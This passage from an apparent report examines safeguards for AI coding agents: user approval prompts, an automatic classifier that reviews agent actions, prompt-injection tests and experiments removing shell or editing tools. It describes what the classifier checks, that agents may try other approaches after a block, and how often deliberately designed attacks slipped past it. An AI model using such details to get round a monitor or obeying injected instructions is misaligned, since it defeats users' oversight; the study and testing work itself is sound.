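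The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of users who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection that approval was meant to provide. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts turned off.

### Human approval and automatic review

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to have given plans more thought.

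Anthropic ran an experiment to test this more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a model reviews each action instead of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

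| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

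The experiment probably understates how well people would do on their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the drop in refusals over a session is good evidence that people pay less attention as they see more prompts.

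Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude plans in August 2026. Claude Code applies rules first, but ignores very broad ones such as `Bash(python:*)`. The classifier then looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. Before a `git push`, it checks whether the destination is public, and before `git reset --hard`, it checks what uncommitted work the command would discard.

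When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into real coding trajectories. It missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after improvements made during the project. The attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

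Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models. But the average success rate was only 0.09 percent with permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are better evidence that automatic review can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

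Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned these tests. Despite the headline figures, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments because the classifier may allow some risky actions. The company also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

None of these figures measures the effect of approval on a benchmark score. Benchmarks run unattended, and Yang and colleagues turned off approval and the products' own sandboxes in both Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25 percent more pull requests, but those users chose the setting and may already have differed from other users. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That comparison reflects how often approval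 stops an agent, but it doesn't measure how often approval changes the result.

### Fewer tools with the same authority

Experiments on restricted tools do measure scores, but many of them leave the agent's authority almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared three settings:

- the product's normal tools
- a shell and tools for reading and searching, but no editing tools
- one tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands in a session that stays open

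They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks, such as data processing. Each agent attempted each task three times in every setting. The table compares `execute_code` with whichever of the other two settings was cheaper.

| Scaffold and tasks | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 | −24.6%* |
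| Codex CLI, computation | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Codex CLI, SWE-bench | +0.3 | −19.9%* |

Only the differences marked with an asterisk are statistically significant. The costs are estimates based on the full price for most input, without the usual discounts for repeated text.

The effect on cost depended on how each agent used the tool. With Codex on SWE-bench, a script often replaced several tool calls, reducing the average from 22.9 calls per run to 17.1. Scripts also shortened very long outputs. In Claude Code, the agent had to write a script for every edit and produced 40 percent more output. Much of the extra cost came from difficult tasks. On tasks the agent usually solved in all three settings, the cost difference fell from 14.4 to 4.1 percent.

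These results support a shorter tool list as a way to save money in some cases, but not as a safety measure, because an agent with `execute_code` still has the authority of a shell.

Liu and Han's test of Claude Code without its editing tools has the same limitation. They ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, removing the editing tools in one test and the shell in another. Web search was off in both.

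| | Unmodified | Editing tools removed | Shell removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run | 36, 35, 35 | 36, 37 | 34 |
| Outcomes that differed from the unmodified runs | – | 16 and 7 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Median reasoning tokens per task | 4,916–5,927 | 5,378–5,853 | 10,031 |
| Steps per task | 32–39 | 28–31 | 26 |
| Average cost per task | $1.51–1.83 | $1.42–1.63 | $1.86 |

Liu and Han compared each restricted run's 45 outcomes with those of all three unmodified runs, making 135 comparisons per restricted run. The unmodified runs differed from one another in 6 of 135 comparisons.

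Liu and Han call the version without editing tools "bash only", but it kept Claude Code's file reader. The agent could still read, search, edit and run code. It lost a convenient way to edit, which Opus 5 evidently didn't need. A weaker model might need it, since Mistral-Medium-3.5's score fell sharply with bash alone.

### Claude Code without a shell

Removing the shell takes away much more. The agent could still read and change files, but it couldn't run programs. It probably also had a search tool, since Claude Code leaves out its search tool only when a shell is available. On the login-form task, it could have found and edited `forms.py`, but it couldn't have run `repro.py` to confirm the bug or Django's tests to check the fix.

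Even so, Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 tasks, one fewer than in the weaker unmodified runs. It wrote about twice as many reasoning tokens, perhaps because it had to work out what the code would do instead of running it. The cost per task was about the same.

In the table, the unmodified runs solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks and the run without a shell solved 34, so it must differ from them on at least two, one and one tasks respectively. These minimums add up to four, the number of differences Liu and Han found. Every difference was therefore a task that the agent solved with a shell and failed without one.

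The run without a shell failed two tasks that the first unmodified run solved, and it solved no additional ones. This difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.50$). With no gains, a loss of at least six tasks would have been needed for significance. The 95 percent interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4, so a serious loss is still possible. There was also only one run without a shell.

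The tasks may also make a shell look less useful than it is. Frontier models can reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory, and testing a memorized fix adds little. For a new bug, running the code may be the only way to find the cause.

An agent without a shell still has some authority. It can write code that the verifier or a developer will later run. If its file tools can reach outside the repository, it may also be able to read passwords or change the user's settings. To prevent this, a company has to restrict the file tools too.

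The result is encouraging for setups where an agent only proposes a patch and a separate system runs the tests. A stronger test would compare the two versions of Claude Code on several hundred recent bugs, running each more than once. It should also include weaker models, because Opus 5 may be unusually good at predicting what code will do without running it.
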